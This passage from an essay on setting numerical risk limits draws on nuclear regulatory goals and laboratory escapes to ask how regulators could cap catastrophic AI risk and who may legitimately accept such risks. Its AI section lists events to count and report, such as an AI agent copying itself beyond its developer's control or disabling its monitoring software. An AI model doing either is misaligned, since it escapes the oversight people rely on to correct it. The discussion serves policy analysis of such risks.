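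The limit on core damage starts from a yearly risk of dying of cancer of 2 in 1,000. The reactor may add a thousandth of that, or 2 in a million. In the worst release after an evacuation, people within ten miles had a 0.4% chance of dying of cancer later. Dividing 2 × 10⁻⁶ by 0.004 gives a limit of 5 × 10⁻⁴ a year, which was rounded down to 10⁻⁴. This assumes that core damage always leads to such a release, although most reactors have a containment building meant to prevent it.

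The advantage of these benchmarks is that people can count core melts. Melts have occurred once every 1,900 to 7,000 reactor-years, depending on what counts as a melt, which is more often than the benchmark of once every 10,000.

Both figures are rougher than they look because they rest on one plant. White points out that the release behind the core-damage figure accounted for only 0.2% of Surry's cancer risk, so the calculation is very cautious for that plant. NRC also warned that the benchmarks may not suit other types of reactor, whose releases could differ in size and timing. NRC told its staff to use its goals only for general purposes and not to base decisions about particular licences on them. The commissioners later rejected a staff proposal to make the 0.1% goals a licensing requirement for new reactors.

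Limiting earlier events would work fairly well for the laboratory. If one escape of the virus in 1,000 starts a pandemic with a billion deaths, the original laboratory has an escape about once in ten years, and a limit of one in a million per year on the pandemic becomes a limit of one escape in 1,000 years. Inspectors would have a 95% chance of seeing an escape from the original laboratory within 30 years. Confirming that the safer laboratory complied would take 3,000 years of operation without an escape, which 100 similar laboratories could accumulate between them in 30 years.

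Counting escapes can still mislead. If the owners made the laboratory safer by stockpiling a vaccine, escapes would be as frequent as before, so the count would not show the improvement. Staff might also hide accidents that could close their laboratory. Farquhar and colleagues saw the same danger in insurance and suggested forbidding insurers to raise premiums after a reported accident. A regulator who relies on counting escapes cannot ignore the reported ones, but could punish concealment more severely than the escape itself.

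### What an AI version would need

An AI counterpart would first need a limit on the catastrophe itself. The nuclear goals can't provide one, because they limit the risk to the average neighbour, and the number of neighbours cancels out of the calculation. Regulators would then have to choose which earlier events to count. Candidates include the theft of a model's weights (the numbers needed to run it), an AI agent copying itself to computers outside its developer's control, and a model disabling the software that monitors it. Companies would need shared definitions of these events and a duty to report them.

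The hardest part would be finding the equivalent of Surry's 3%. Suppose the limit for an AI catastrophe with a billion deaths is one in a million per year. If one uncontrolled copy in 1,000 led to such a catastrophe, the limit would allow one uncontrolled copy every 1,000 years. If only one in ten million did, it would allow ten a year. Nobody has the data to choose between these figures, whereas Surry's analysts could use the reactor's design, the local weather and what doctors know about radiation.

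This method also would not make a very strict limit practical, because limits on earlier events help only if the limit on the catastrophe is already within a few orders of magnitude of a frequency people can observe. The two nuclear divisions raise the permitted frequency by factors of 33 and 250. If one uncontrolled copy in 1,000 led to disaster, the extended British limit of 10⁻¹¹ for the disaster would become a limit of 10⁻⁸ for uncontrolled copies, which is still far too low to check.

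Koessler and colleagues recommend a related method for AI that uses model capabilities instead of accidents. They cite American nuclear regulators as a rare precedent for using a risk limit in this indirect way. A company can test capabilities before it releases a model, whereas it learns about thefts and escapes only when they happen. But a capability test doesn't measure how well the safeguards work in practice, so a regulator would probably want both.

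Researchers have started to build the necessary risk models. Ziosi and colleagues point to methods by Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) for identifying and analysing AI risks, and to a complete risk-management framework by Campos and colleagues (2025). Both adapt practices from nuclear power and aviation. Ziosi and colleagues describe such work on advanced AI as limited so far. Methods for anticipating misuse are immature, particularly because a model's abilities depend on how people prompt it and which tools they connect to it. An AI company may also replace its model within months, whereas a reactor's design changes slowly enough for engineers to refine one analysis over decades.

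### Stuart Russell's figures

In the 2025 interview, Russell proposes a limit for AI. He takes one in ten million per year as the acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown and concludes that the acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He adds that AI systems are therefore 100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow.

Those multiples imply a present risk of about 1 in 1,000 per year, roughly equivalent to a 10% chance over a century. Some people in the industry think the risk is higher. Franzen (2026) reports in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction by AI within a decade above 10%. That averages more than 1% a year, or between one million and ten million times Russell's limits.

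Russell starts from a meltdown frequency 1,000 times lower than the American benchmark for core damage and closer to what manufacturers claim for their newest reactors. Russell then requires extinction to be only 10 to 100 times rarer than a meltdown, which is lenient by comparison. On a line with slope -1, that ratio would make sense only if a meltdown killed between 80 million and 800 million people. Russell's limits for extinction allow between 8 and 80 expected deaths a year, 800 to 8,000 times as many as the extended British line allows.

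Russell's range is better read as an order-of-magnitude judgement than as a derivation. It is close to 0.1% of the two bounds on natural extinction risk that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues hold with modest confidence, which works out to 1 in 87 million and 1 in 870 million. The agreement is a coincidence, but it means that someone could reach the range without relying on the meltdown figure.

No AI company could currently show that it met these limits. When companies say they cannot comply with any numerical limit, Russell answers that nobody would accept this excuse from a nuclear power station. This is a strong argument that companies should bear the burden of proof. But if governments accepted it, the choice of limit would hardly matter for now, because no company could demonstrate a risk as low as one in a million, let alone one in a billion.

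### Who can accept a risk for everyone?

Britain's limit for industrial sites has some democratic basis, because the people living on Canvey Island could vote against the ministers who accepted the risk. Most victims of a pandemic that began in a British laboratory would have had no such vote. Reid warned about this lack of accountability. Pricing the risk would not help if each government counted only harm to its own citizens, because a country with 4% of the world's population would charge the laboratory's owners for only 4% of the harm.

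One response is to ask for consent, which Koessler and colleagues list among the conditions that can make a risk acceptable. Requiring everyone's consent would let any one of eight billion people stop the project. Governments could consent for their citizens, but then each could demand payment for its agreement, and a dictator's consent is poor evidence of what the population wants. A majority vote of governments would still impose the risk on countries that voted against it. A country's veto could also leave people elsewhere to die in any natural pandemics that the laboratory's vaccines would have prevented.

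Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate bodies to set limits on AI risk, and mention public consultation as a way to involve other people. Setting limits this way is more legitimate than leaving the decision to companies. Russell warned that governments are struggling to keep up while the companies race one another and gamble with the future of the species (Fortune, 2026). He told NDTV that governments should "set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence", which would amount to a series of points on a criterion line. He also said that one chief executive had described a Chernobyl-scale disaster as the best case, because it would make governments regulate.

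Experts who propose limits have no mandate either. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue that the dominant approach to existential risk is undemocratic because it defines such risk as the loss of vast future value, on ethical assumptions that most people do not share. This criticism applies most directly to limits such as 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻²², which depend on what the present generation owes to people who may never exist. It applies less to a limit that counts only deaths among people now alive, since nearly everyone agrees that those deaths matter. But a wider vote on limits could not establish how likely a catastrophe is, and future people could not take part in it.

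Some designs need less international agreement than others. A government already has the power to inspect laboratories and data centres on its own territory, so it could limit escapes and thefts without a treaty. Foreign governments could also verify such events more easily than a calculated probability. For pricing, Farquhar and colleagues suggest that leading journals could refuse to publish certain research without proof of insurance, a rule that would reach scientists in every country. They acknowledge that strict rules in a few places might drive risky research elsewhere, but expect many scientists to prefer staying at the best laboratories. Journals couldn't enforce this rule on an AI company that doesn't need to publish its results, so a limit on global risk from AI would depend much more on agreement between governments.
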